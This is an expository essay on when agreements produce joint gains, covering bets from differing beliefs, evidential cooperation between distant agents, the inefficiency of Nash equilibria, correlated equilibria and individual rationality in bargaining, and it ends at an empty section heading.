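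A bet can have the same algebra as a swap of fruit. Gilboa and colleagues show this with two people who each have a dollar and disagree about whether oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year. One thinks the probability is 2/3 and the other thinks 1/3. If we replace apples with "dollars if oil is above 100" and bananas with "dollars if it isn't", we get the same two utility functions as before, and the bet again raises each person's utility from 1 to 4/3.

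They argue that the two trades nevertheless differ because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. Someone who likes apples and someone who likes bananas can both be right about their tastes, but a probability can't be both 2/3 and 1/3. They therefore propose a stricter standard, under which a trade counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and would still prefer it under some single belief that they all shared. The rain bet fails this standard because if Ann and Ben both gave rain a probability of q, Ann would expect 2q − 1 and Ben would expect 1 − 2q. These add up to zero, so they can't both be positive.

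The standard allows some trades between people who disagree. In another of their examples, a computer scientist has an idea for a company that would make 10 million dollars if it succeeded and lose the initial million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 0.9 but won't risk her own money. An investor puts it at only 0.3, but he is indifferent to risk and provides the million in return for half the profit. He would accept the deal at any probability above 1/6, and she gains at any probability above zero, so any shared probability above 1/6 would justify it. The deal is worthwhile because it moves risk to someone who minds it less, not because they disagree.

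The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin had raised a broader objection in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), which he wrote in 1997. He imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a rich neighbour at no cost. Half its people want the bridge because they think it will end their traditional way of life, which they dislike. The other half love that way of life and want the bridge because they think it will bring a little convenience and change nothing else. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two halves disagree about what it will do and about whether their way of life is worth keeping.

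Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge. In his view, a preference isn't itself a reason, so the observer has to look at the reasons behind it, and here they conflict. He concludes only that the agreement doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, not that the observer should oppose it. Theorists still face this problem when they try to combine many people's preferences into one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a series of impossibility theorems to cases where differences in taste and differences in belief cancel out.

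One reply is that probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of what people choose. On that view Ann and Ben have no fact to be wrong about, and a difference in beliefs is as good a basis for trade as a difference in tastes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this is coherent but point out that people ask experts how likely something is, whereas they don't ask experts about their own tastes, such as whether they like bananas.

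In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) responds by asking on what grounds society should stop two investors from trading if both know they are trading only because they disagree and nobody else will bear any cost. He also doubts that regulators could tell such trades apart from useful ones. For example, a contract on rain is a pure bet between two office workers but insurance for a farmer. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) explains that somebody might have to work out each customer's motives before a trade went through, and the delay would make it harder for people to reduce the risks they already face.

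*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* gives a formal version of the reply. It assumes that a regulator never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If the regulator accepts several unrelated trades of that kind, it should also accept them side by side, and if it accepts two unrelated trades side by side, it should accept each one alone. The only policy that meets all three requirements is to allow every trade.

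These replies are mostly about whether anyone should interfere, while Mongin's objection is about whether unanimous agreement shows that an outcome is better, so both could be right. Ann and Ben each have a reason to accept the bet, which is all that voluntary participation requires, although each might reconsider on learning how willing the other is to bet. But counting their two expected gains of 0.4 among the benefits of trade would be misleading, because the bet doesn't make both of them better off under any single view of the weather.

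### Cooperating without contact

Beliefs can also affect gains that don't come from betting. In an ordinary trade, each party can see what the other has to offer. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal for cooperation between agents who will never meet or communicate, and who can only guess whether the others exist and what they value.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* introduces the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, whether to take 5 dollars or to give each of the other nineteen 2 dollars. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each person gets more by taking the 5 dollars whatever the others do, but everyone ends up with 5 dollars if they all take and 38 dollars if they all give.

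Now suppose that the organiser picked the twenty because they think alike. One person's giving is then evidence that the others will give too, though it doesn't cause them to. Under evidential decision theory, people should judge an action by what they would expect to happen if they took it, including what it reveals about others. If each of the others is more likely to give, by c, when one person gives than when that person doesn't, the expected benefit of giving is 38c dollars, which exceeds the 5-dollar cost when c is above about 13 percentage points. Under causal decision theory, in its usual form, only what an action brings about counts, so each person should take the 5 dollars however similar the players are.

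Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it contains many distant civilisations, some of which reason much as we do. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is little suffering left where you live. You could reduce it a bit further, for a gain of 1 by your standards, or do something worth 100 to agents who care about art and science. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art may face the opposite choice, in a world full of interesting things and suffering. If your decisions are correlated, your choice to help is evidence that the other agent will help too. The gains come from diminishing returns, as before, but the parties must also care about places they will never see.

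In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out how strong the correlations must be. Suppose some agents ("clippers") want only paperclips, and in their part of the universe a paperclip costs 6 dollars and a staple costs 1. Other agents ("staplers") want only staples, and in their part paperclips and staples each cost 6 dollars. The clippers have a comparative advantage in staples, since they can make six staples by giving up one paperclip. A clipper and a stapler could both gain a lot if they could sign a contract.

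Suppose instead that each can only make the other 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Finnveden's test multiplies each side's influence by the amount of good it can do per unit given up, and a deal is possible if the product is greater than 1. Here it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06,

so no deal is possible.

The result changes if there are vast numbers of both kinds. A clipper's decision is then also evidence about what other clippers will do, and nearly all of the cost comes from their making fewer paperclips. If clippers influence each other by 20 percentage points, and staplers do the same, the test becomes

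(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5,

and a deal is possible. With equal numbers on both sides, it could be that each clipper gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each stapler gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips. A clipper then expects to lose 0.2 paperclips for every other clipper and to gain 0.25 for every stapler. A stapler expects to lose 0.5 staples for every other stapler and to gain 0.6 for every clipper. Only the ratio of the correlations matters, so even weak ones can support a deal if they are not much weaker between groups than within them.

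Forethought applies the same reasoning to moral public goods. An agent who spends a dollar on a private project should expect correlated agents to do the same, so it can't rely on them to fund the public good. The multiplier is the number of correlated agents who share the agent's public values divided by the number who share its private ones. It could be enormous even for a dictator with nobody nearby to trade with.

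### How doubt shrinks the gains

Treutlein calculates how the gains from such cooperation shrink as it becomes more likely that the other agents want the same things as you. In his model there are two types of agent with different goals, both equally common, and so many agents that what any one of them does for itself hardly matters. Each agent gives a probability p to any other agent being of its own type. Each has r units to spend, and f(x) is the utility that x units produce. Without cooperation, an agent expects pf(r) from each of the others, because only its own type does anything for its goals. If every agent instead spends a share s on its own type's goals and the rest on the other type's, that becomes

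pf(sr) + (1 − p)f((1 − s)r).

He assumes that the agents settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which here is the s that makes this as large as possible. The table, calculated from his formulas, gives the gain as a percentage of pf(r).

| Probability that another agent is of one's own type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 1 billion | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
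| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 3/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| 9/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% | 11% |

The first row repeats the earlier example of two parties who split their spending evenly. The last column shows what an agent would gain if everyone could serve both goals in full, so that it got f(r) from every other agent and not only from its own type. That gain is (1 − p)/p, which is the upper bound for any shape of returns in this model.

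With square-root returns, the gains nearly vanish by p = 3/4. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", following Stuart Armstrong, who first observed it. Each agent expects fewer of the others to be of the other type, and it also expects less from each of them, since they have the same doubts. At p = 3/4, the best deal has each agent spend only a tenth of its resources on the other type's goals. With logarithmic returns, it spends a quarter, and the gains shrink less because that quarter achieves a lot. The larger r is, the closer the gains come to their upper limit. Eric Drexler calls this situation "Paretotopia", in which making a deal at all matters far more to everyone than getting a better share of it.

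Doubting that the others reason similarly has the same effect in the model, because an agent whose decisions are unrelated to yours has nothing to offer you. The main objection to ECL raises such doubts. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this applies at least to humans and early AI systems, and probably to advanced superintelligences.

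Oesterheld holds that the decision whether to cooperate is correlated across agents with different values, and without that correlation there would be little reason to cooperate with them. Finnveden expects agents to have more influence over others like themselves, but doesn't say how much more. The Forethought note reports disagreement among its authors about how closely values and ways of deciding are correlated, and therefore about how large the multiplier is.

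With sixfold leverage, the clippers and staplers can both gain only if the correlation between the groups is at least 41 per cent as strong as the correlation within them. In Finnveden's example the figure is 50 per cent, so a moderately weaker correlation between the groups would rule out a deal. If each group's influence on the other were 5 percentage points instead of 10, the product would fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and no exchange of staples for paperclips would be worthwhile for both.

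## How often does self-interested play leave everyone room to gain?

Most of the examples so far have a joint gain by design, so they don't show how common joint gains are. To find out, we can suppose that each party does what is best for itself, take the resulting Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point (one choice among several), and check whether another outcome would be better for everyone. The prisoner's dilemma has such an outcome, but that game might be unusual.

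### Small adjustments

Suppose two flatmates share a room. Cara controls the heating and Dev controls the lights, each with a dial that runs from 0 to 1.

| | Ideal heating | Ideal lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dev | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For each dial, a flatmate loses the square of the distance between the actual setting and their ideal setting. Whatever the other does, Cara does best to set the heating to 0.2 and Dev does best to set the lights to 0.8, so this is the only Nash equilibrium. Each then loses 0.4² = 0.16, all from the dial the other controls. If Cara turns the heating up by 0.01, she loses 0.0001 and Dev gains 0.0079. If Dev dims the lights by 0.01, he loses and Cara gains the same amounts, so making both changes leaves both better off. If they meet halfway, with the heating at 0.4 and the lights at 0.6, each loses only 0.08.

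The game is a version of one that Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, uses to illustrate a general theorem. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two players' actions. If each player is at a best point inside its range, then

∂u₁/∂x₁ = 0 and ∂u₂/∂x₂ = 0.

The first small concession then barely lowers a player's own payoff, as it did for Alice, so both can gain if each player's action affects the other's payoff. The equilibrium can be Pareto optimal only if ∂u₁/∂x₂ or ∂u₂/∂x₁ is also zero. That makes three equations in two unknowns. The first two normally have only a few solutions, and the third would hold at one of them only by coincidence. For Cara and Dev, the third holds only if they have the same ideal heating or the same ideal lighting.

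With more players, there are still more equations than unknowns. An equilibrium in which no player's action is at the limit of its range must satisfy one equation for each action variable. For the equilibrium to be Pareto optimal as well, there must be a way to weight the players' payoffs so that the weighted effects of any small change in actions sum to zero, which adds at least one equation.

The argument can fail if a player is at a vertex of its strategy set, which for a dial means either end. Suppose both flatmates want the room colder than the dial allows. Cara sets the heating to 0, and Dev, who has the lights as he likes them, could not do better under any agreement. Small changes in their preferences wouldn't alter this. Dubey proved that in a generic game with smooth payoff functions, an equilibrium can be Pareto optimal only if at least one player is at a vertex.

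"Generic" here means that the theorem holds for an open dense set of games. If it holds for a game, it still holds after any sufficiently small change to the payoffs, and if it fails, some arbitrarily small change will make it hold. The exceptions include games in which the players' interests are strictly opposed or one player's action makes no difference to the others. These games are rare among all possible payoff functions, but they need not be rare in practice. For example, two people dividing a fixed sum of money have opposed interests because any amount one gains, the other loses.

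The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gains are. If Dev's ideal heating were 0.21, the equilibrium would still leave both flatmates room to gain, but no agreement could improve Dev's payoff by more than 0.0001.

### Pure and mixed strategies

In many games, the players choose from a short list of actions and may randomise among them. A strategy is then a set of probabilities, and the vertices are the pure strategies, in which the player picks one action for certain. Dubey shows that the theorem covers these games too. For almost all payoffs, an equilibrium in which every player randomises is not Pareto optimal. Matching pennies is an exception because the players' interests are strictly opposed, even though both randomise. Almost any small change to its payoffs would make a small joint gain possible.

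Equilibria in pure strategies can also leave everyone room to gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects confess in equilibrium, though both would do better if both stayed silent. We need another method to learn how often this happens.

### Drawing payoffs at random

In 1998, J. E. Cohen published a study of games in which every player's payoff in every outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Taylor's workshop slides, *How Often Should One Cooperate?* (2010), give Cohen's formula for the chance that a pure equilibrium is Pareto optimal among the pure outcomes. This chance doesn't depend on which distribution is used, because only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

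With two players and two actions each, we can work out the chance that both could gain without using the formula. From an equilibrium, each player can reach one other outcome by deviating alone, and would be worse off there. Only the diagonally opposite outcome, where both change their actions, could be better for both. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the better of two random draws, and their payoff in the opposite outcome is a third draw, which is higher than the other two one time in three. The chance that this happens for both players is ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

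If each player has m actions, then (m − 1)² outcomes could be better for both, and each of them is better with probability 1/(m + 1)². The average number of better outcomes is

((m − 1)/(m + 1))²,

which rises towards 1 as m increases. The chance of at least one rises more slowly, to 20 per cent with three actions and to a limit of about 40 per cent. This is because the better outcomes come in clusters. If both players' equilibrium payoffs happen to be low, many outcomes beat them, and if either is very high, usually none does. Cohen found that however many players there are, adding actions never pushes the chance above 1 − 1/e in the limit, or about 63 per cent.

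Adding players, by contrast, eventually lowers the chance that an equilibrium is worse for everyone than some other pure outcome. With two actions each, the chance is 11.1 per cent for two players, 12.4 for three, 10.5 for four and 8 for five, and it keeps falling towards zero. Each new player doubles the number of outcomes, but an alternative must also give that player more than the equilibrium does, which happens only one time in three.

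With many players and independent payoffs, the equilibrium is usually Pareto optimal because hardly any change would suit everybody, so its optimality doesn't mean that large groups do well by acting selfishly. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win–win outcomes* reports that a quarter of two-player games have an outcome that is best for both players, but fewer than one in a billion six-player games have one that is best for all six.

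Cohen's percentages also understate how often the players can both gain if they can agree to draw lots. For example, a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) is better for both than an equilibrium of (1, 1), even if no pure outcome is. When players can also pay each other, only the total matters, and in Cohen's simulations of two-player games, the chance of an equilibrium reaching the highest possible total fell rapidly as the number of actions grew.

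These figures leave out games with no pure equilibrium. Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, showed that the chance that a large random game has at least one pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e. About 37 per cent of such games therefore have only equilibria in which at least one player randomises.

### Counting the two-by-two games

Games with two players and two actions each are few enough to count. If each player ranks the four outcomes from worst to best without ties, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible pairs of rankings. Counting games that differ only in how the actions are labelled as the same leaves 144, and also ignoring which player is which leaves 78. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games (2023)* traces this classification to Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer's 1966 taxonomy. *TMGBench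 (2024)*, which tests the strategic reasoning of language models on all 144 games, reports that 108 have one pure equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none.

In seven of the 144 games, the only pure equilibrium is worse for both players than another outcome. To count these games, suppose both players prefer the opposite outcome, where both switch strategies, to the equilibrium. Each player then ranks the opposite outcome above the equilibrium, and the equilibrium above the result of deviating alone. Each player's remaining outcome can go in any of four places in that player's ranking, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 such games. In nine of them, the better outcome is also an equilibrium, and the players only need to coordinate on it. In the other seven, at least one player would gain by deviating from it. Both players would gain in the prisoner's dilemma, but only one would in the other six games.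 Those six form three mirror-image pairs, so the seven games reduce to four of the 78.

The 18 games without a pure equilibrium also usually leave room to gain. Both players randomise in these games, so Dubey's theorem applies, and both can gain except under special payoffs such as those of matching pennies. Together with the seven, that makes 25 of the 144 games, or about one in six. It is hard to extend the count to larger games, because Williams calculated that giving each player three actions raises the number of games from 78 to nearly two billion.

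### How far random games resemble real ones

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that one player's payoffs are unrelated to another's. Taylor compares this case with two extremes, in which the players' interests are either exactly opposed or identical. Her formulas give the following chances that a pure equilibrium in a two-player game is worse for both players than another pure outcome.

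| Players' payoffs | 2 actions each | 3 actions each | Limit with many actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Identical | 25% | 44% | 100% |

The chance that self-interested play leaves everyone room to gain is highest when players want exactly the same thing. They can get stuck in an equilibrium where neither can do better by changing only its own action, even though both would prefer a different combination. With many actions there are many such equilibria, but because the players have no conflict, they could fix the problem just by talking.

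Random payoffs also make every ranking equally likely. The prisoner's dilemma is one game in 144, so it should come up less than 1 per cent of the time. But Taylor's slides begin with a simple way to produce it, in which each of two players can give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. If both do, each gets b − c, and if neither does, each gets 0. Neither gains by giving up c, whatever the other does. Sharing information, keeping a common kitchen clean and limiting pollution can all have this structure, so the prisoner's dilemma is probably much more common in life than in a random draw.

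We can't infer from Cohen's results what share of real situations have a joint gain. The results do show that even when nobody has arranged the payoffs to produce a dilemma, self-interest often leaves room for everyone to gain, though it also often leaves none.

### Following a shared signal

Parties who cannot make binding agreements can sometimes still get part of a joint gain by coordinating their random choices. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can either push ahead or yield. Driver A's payoff is listed first.

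| | B pushes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A pushes | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver pushes and the other yields, and a mixed equilibrium, in which each pushes with probability ½. If B pushes half the time, A expects (0 + 4)/2 = 2 from pushing and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from yielding, so A has no reason to change, and neither does B. Each expects 2, partly because a quarter of the time both push and get nothing.

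If both drivers could see the same coin toss, they could let it decide who pushes, and each would get 2.5 on average. A mediator who speaks to them separately can raise that average. The mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than (0, 0), each with probability ⅓, and tells each driver only what that driver should do.

- A driver told to push knows that the other has to yield, and gets 4 by pushing instead of 3 by yielding.
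- A driver told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to push or yield. Yielding is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and pushing is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the driver has no reason to disobey.

Each driver expects (4 + 1 + 3)/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. This probability distribution over outcomes is a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If a mediator draws an outcome from the distribution and tells each player only its own part, no player can gain by deviating while the others comply. Each driver would get 3 if both always yielded, but no correlated equilibrium achieves that, because a driver who was sure the other would yield would push.

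This version of Aumann's game appears in *Extreme Equilibria*, where Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) ask when correlation can improve on a Nash equilibrium. They show that in a generic game, if three or more players randomise in an equilibrium, some correlated equilibrium does better by almost any objective. When each of n players randomises between two actions, this is because a correlated equilibrium has to satisfy at most 2n conditions, one for each action of each player. Almost any objective has a single best correlated equilibrium, which lies at a corner of the set, and at a corner, at most 2n + 1 outcomes are possible. But if all n players randomise independently, all 2ⁿ outcomes are possible. With three players that is 8 outcomes, and a corner can have at most 7, so the Nash equilibrium is not a corner and another correlated equilibrium must be better. With two players there are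 4 outcomes and the limit is 5, so the argument doesn't apply.

"Almost any objective" includes objectives that the players don't share, such as making one of them as well off as possible at the others' expense. Rudov and colleagues prove that the players' total payoff can also be higher, but a higher total may leave some players worse off. By their theorem, some correlated equilibrium is better for every player if at least 8 + log₂ n of the n players randomise. The smallest group that can meet this condition has 12 players, all of whom must randomise. In a group of a million, 28 are enough. The two drivers show that the condition is not necessary.

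Some large groups can do much better with correlation than in any Nash equilibrium. In one of Rudov and colleagues' examples, each person decides whether to join an activity. Staying out is worth 0, and if a fraction θ of the group joins, joining is worth

8θ(1 − θ) − 1,

which is positive when between about 15 and 85 per cent join. In a large group, every Nash equilibrium gives everyone a payoff close to 0, because whenever joining is worth more than that, more people join. Now suppose that with probability 0.77 a mediator picks 65 per cent of the group at random and asks them to join, and otherwise asks nobody. Those who are asked get 0.83 from joining. Those who aren't asked might do well by joining anyway, but if nobody else has joined they will lose 1, and this risk is just large enough to keep them out. Before the draw, each person expects 0.41, compared with the 0.55 that the group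 could average if everyone simply obeyed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so neither would follow advice to stay silent. As *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* points out, the game's only correlated equilibrium is its Nash equilibrium, in which both confess. They can both do better than that only if something makes them keep an agreement to stay silent.

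### Shared and opposed interests

When the players can make binding agreements and pay each other, there is a simple way to measure the room for gain. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a shared part, in which both players always receive the same amount, and an opposed part, in which one receives exactly what the other loses. If the players' payoffs in an outcome are a and b, then

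(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| First vendor | Second vendor | Profits | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
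| Airport | Beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach | Airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach | Beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make 400 dollars between them. The shared part is then 200 dollars each, but it would be 340 if the second vendor went to the airport. The second vendor won't go there without being paid, because they would make 80 dollars instead of 100. If the first vendor pays them 160 dollars to have the beach alone, the first ends up with 440 dollars and the second with 240. Each is 140 dollars better off, which is the difference between 340 and 200. With payments, two players can both gain whenever their equilibrium doesn't maximise the shared part.

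Kalai and Kalai's solution for any such game adds the most that the shared part can give to what each player would get if they played the opposed part as a game of its own. Here, both vendors would go to the beach in the opposed game, for payoffs of 100 and −100, and adding 340 to each gives 440 and 240 again. (In other games, the opposed part can lead to different actions from the original equilibrium.)

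Without payments, the vendors could still both gain by tossing a coin each day for the beach, which would give them 420 and 140 on average. But the split into two parts wouldn't help them much, because it requires adding one player's payoff to the other's. Kalai and Kalai can add the payoffs because they measure both in money and assume that neither player minds risk.

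## Why would no one take part without a gain?

The second hot-dog vendor earns 100 dollars at the shared beach and would earn 80 at the airport, so they won't move for less than 20 dollars. Bargaining theorists apply the same reasoning to every agreement. Their argument has four premises:

- An agreement binds only the parties that consent to it.
- Each party compares what it expects from the agreement with its own disagreement payoff.
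- A party that expects less from the agreement refuses.
- A party that expects the same either way has no reason to join.

If all four are true, everyone has a reason to join an agreement only when it is a joint gain. So if F contains no joint gain, any proposal will leave at least one party with no reason to accept it. Treutlein relies on this when he assumes that a joint gain exists. Without one, he writes, "rational players will decide not to engage in the compromise".

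The argument doesn't assume that anyone is selfish. An altruist whose only aim is to reduce suffering will still refuse a compromise that leaves more suffering than no compromise would.

### Worse off, no better off, better off

The first three premises support only weak individual rationality, the requirement that an agreement leave no party below its disagreement payoff. The strict version, which requires that every party be better off, also needs the fourth premise. That premise is the least secure, because a party can lack a reason to join without having a reason to refuse. For example, the second vendor might or might not move for a payment of exactly 20 dollars.

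In most cases the difference hardly matters. The first vendor, for example, can offer 21 dollars. But if Bill has nothing that Jack wants, he can't offer Jack even a small reward for handing over a pen that Jack has no use for. Jack may hand it over anyway, but if he has to walk across the street to do it, he has a reason not to.

The choice between the two versions also affects what theorists can prove. Nash required his solution to be Pareto optimal, a condition on the parties as a group. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced this condition with strict individual rationality, kept Nash's other three requirements and arrived at the same solution. This is surprising because an outcome can be wasteful even when it is better for both parties than disagreement, as in Bill and Jack's swap of the book for the pen.

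In the proof, Roth first enlarges the set of possible gains by adding every pair of smaller gains, down to zero, which adds no new Pareto optimal outcomes. In Bill and Jack's example, a rule might pick the gains (8, 3) from this enlarged set, although (12, 5) is available. Multiplying all of Bill's gains by 8/12 and all of Jack's by 3/5 then produces a smaller set that lies inside the enlarged one, and moves the point (12, 5) to (8, 3).

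- The rule picked (8, 3) from the larger set. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must also pick (8, 3) from the smaller one.
- The smaller set is the larger one in different units. The rule must therefore pick its old choice in the new units, which is (5.33, 1.8).

It can't do both, so no rule that meets the requirements picks (8, 3). The same argument excludes every outcome that isn't Pareto optimal, and the rest of the proof follows from Nash's theorem.

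The contradiction arises only because both gains are above zero. Shrinking a gain of zero leaves it at zero, so a rule that always picked the disagreement point would pass the test. Roth notes that weak individual rationality is enough for his theorem if we exclude that rule. Without Nash's symmetry requirement, however, the weak version also allows rules such as giving party 1 as much as possible while party 2 stays at its disagreement payoff. If each party could gain up to 1 whatever the other gained, this rule would pick (1, 0), even though party 2 could also have gained 1. The strict version without symmetry allows only rules that maximize a weighted form of Nash's product.

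Roth's result applies only when a joint gain exists, and it depends heavily on independence of irrelevant alternatives. The parties' being able to refuse doesn't prevent waste by itself, because neither Bill nor Jack would have refused (8, 3) if the alternative were no trade.

### A compromise that one party would refuse

Some methods of compromise ignore the disagreement point. Oesterheld suggested that agents with different values could maximise the sum of their utilities, after rescaling each utility function to have the same variance. The rescaling is meant to stop anyone from counting for more merely because of their units of utility. Treutlein objects that this method can leave a party worse off than it would be without the compromise, and gives an example with two players who each choose between A and B.

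| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A | B | −3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| B | A | −1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | B | −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

Each player does best by choosing A whatever the other does, so without an agreement both get 0. Player 1's payoffs average −2 and player 2's average 1, and for each player the squared distances from the average add up to 10. Treutlein subtracts the averages and divides by 10 to get the last column. The sum is highest when player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses A, but player 1 then gets −1, compared with 0 without an agreement.

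Player 1 would refuse, but no other method could have done better. Player 1's payoff is never above 0, and it is 0 only if both choose A, so any change from disagreement would make player 1 worse off. There is therefore no joint gain, or even a weak improvement. Treutlein assumes that a joint gain exists, so the example doesn't show that the method fails in the cases his model covers.

It does fail in some of them. Suppose player 1 can give up two units to give player 2 six, and player 2 can give up two units to give player 1 one. Player 2's payoffs are then about 2.8 times as spread out as player 1's, so after rescaling, one unit for player 1 counts as much as about 2.8 for player 2. The rescaled sum is highest when both help, which gives them payoffs of −1 and 4 before rescaling. Player 1 would refuse this too, even though both players could gain. If player 2 helps and player 1 helps with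 probability 0.4, their expected payoffs are 0.2 and 0.4.

### Before or after learning the facts

A party's expected gain depends on what it knows when it decides. With d = (1, 1), both parties welcome a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) because each expects 2, but the loser gets 0 and would have done better without an agreement. *Properties of Social Choice Functions* (Narahari, 2012) defines a version of individual rationality for each stage at which a party might be free to withdraw.

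| Last chance to withdraw | What the agreement must give each party | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning its own circumstances | At least its disagreement payoff on average | Ex ante |
| After learning its own circumstances but not the others' | At least its disagreement payoff on average, in each of those circumstances | Interim |
| After the outcome is known | At least its disagreement payoff every time | Ex post |

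Ex post individual rationality implies interim individual rationality, which implies ex ante individual rationality. If learning the result counts as learning one's own circumstances, the coin toss is individually rational only ex ante.

An example in the economist Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows how much the timing can matter. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each possibility is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. Myerson calls a trader "weak" if they would accept a wide range of prices (the seller at $0, the buyer at $100) and "strong" otherwise.

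A mediator asks each trader which type they are. Two weak traders trade at 50 dollars, and two strong traders don't trade. A weak and a strong trader have 20 dollars of gains to share, but a weak trader may pretend to be strong to get a better price. The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes calling off the trade when only one trader claims to be strong. The larger the weak trader's share of the gains, the less often the mediator has to do this.

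| Weak trader's profit from trading with a strong one | Chance that they trade | Weak trader expects | Strong trader expects | Each expects before knowing their type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/2 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | $15.63 |
| $20 | 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | $16.67 |
| $25 | 1 | $37.50 | −$2.50 | $17.50 |

Myerson gives the plans in the first three rows. He stops at 20 dollars because beyond that a strong trader would lose by taking part. The last row follows from the same formulas if we drop this limit. Traders who could bind themselves before learning their types would both prefer the plan in that row, because it makes every worthwhile trade happen. But a seller who already knows that the object is worth 80 dollars would refuse, since he would have to sell it for 75.

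When the weak trader's profit is 20 dollars, a strong trader expects to gain nothing, and Myerson assumes that traders accept as long as they don't lose. If a strong trader insisted on gaining something, the mediator could lower the weak trader's profit to 19.90 dollars. The strong trader would then expect to gain about 4 cents, and the chance of trade would fall only from 83.3 to 83.1 per cent.

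The participation argument therefore has to specify when the parties decide whether to take part. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how the timing of commitment affects what parties can achieve by contract when each has private information. Timing also affects which agreements count as efficient. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when welfare is measured and in whether people's incentives to lie are taken into account. They also give an example of a rule that is efficient given those incentives but that everyone might vote to reject.

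### Sympathy and commitment

People sometimes help others at their own expense. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 that economists had treated several different motives as one. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists the three he distinguished as self-interest, sympathy and commitment. You act from sympathy if you help because other people's suffering makes you miserable, and from commitment if their suffering doesn't make you feel any worse but you help because you think it is right.

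Sympathy fits easily into the theory. Suppose player 1 in Treutlein's example values each unit that player 2 receives at half a unit of its own. By choosing B, player 1 then gives up one unit and gains the equivalent of one and a half through player 2's payoff. But player 1 will now choose B without any agreement, and since player 2 can't do better than 3, there is nothing left to agree on. Sympathy has moved the disagreement point without creating a gain from agreeing. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume similarly thought that nobody would need promises or property if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves.

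Commitment is harder to accommodate. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, a person who acts from commitment chooses an outcome they do not prefer. Player 1 might choose B from a sense of duty to help when the other player's gain is so much larger, while still wishing the duty didn't exist. Player 1 would then take part without a gain, which contradicts the premise that a party refuses whenever it expects less.

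Theorists can reply that player 1 must have preferred B, all things considered, because it chose B. If they define preference this way, no one can voluntarily join an agreement without a gain, because whatever a person chooses counts as a gain. The claim is then true by definition, so we can't learn anything from it about how people behave.

Even on this definition, the condition that a joint gain exists can fail. If we learn from other choices how the parties rank the outcomes, we may find that F contains none that they all rank above disagreement. Under the broad definition, though, a gain need not be a benefit. Player 1 may "gain" by doing its duty and be worse off in every ordinary sense. Theorists who want to say that voluntary agreements benefit everyone who signs them need a narrower definition of utility, and then they have to admit that people sometimes sign without benefiting.

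### Forced participation

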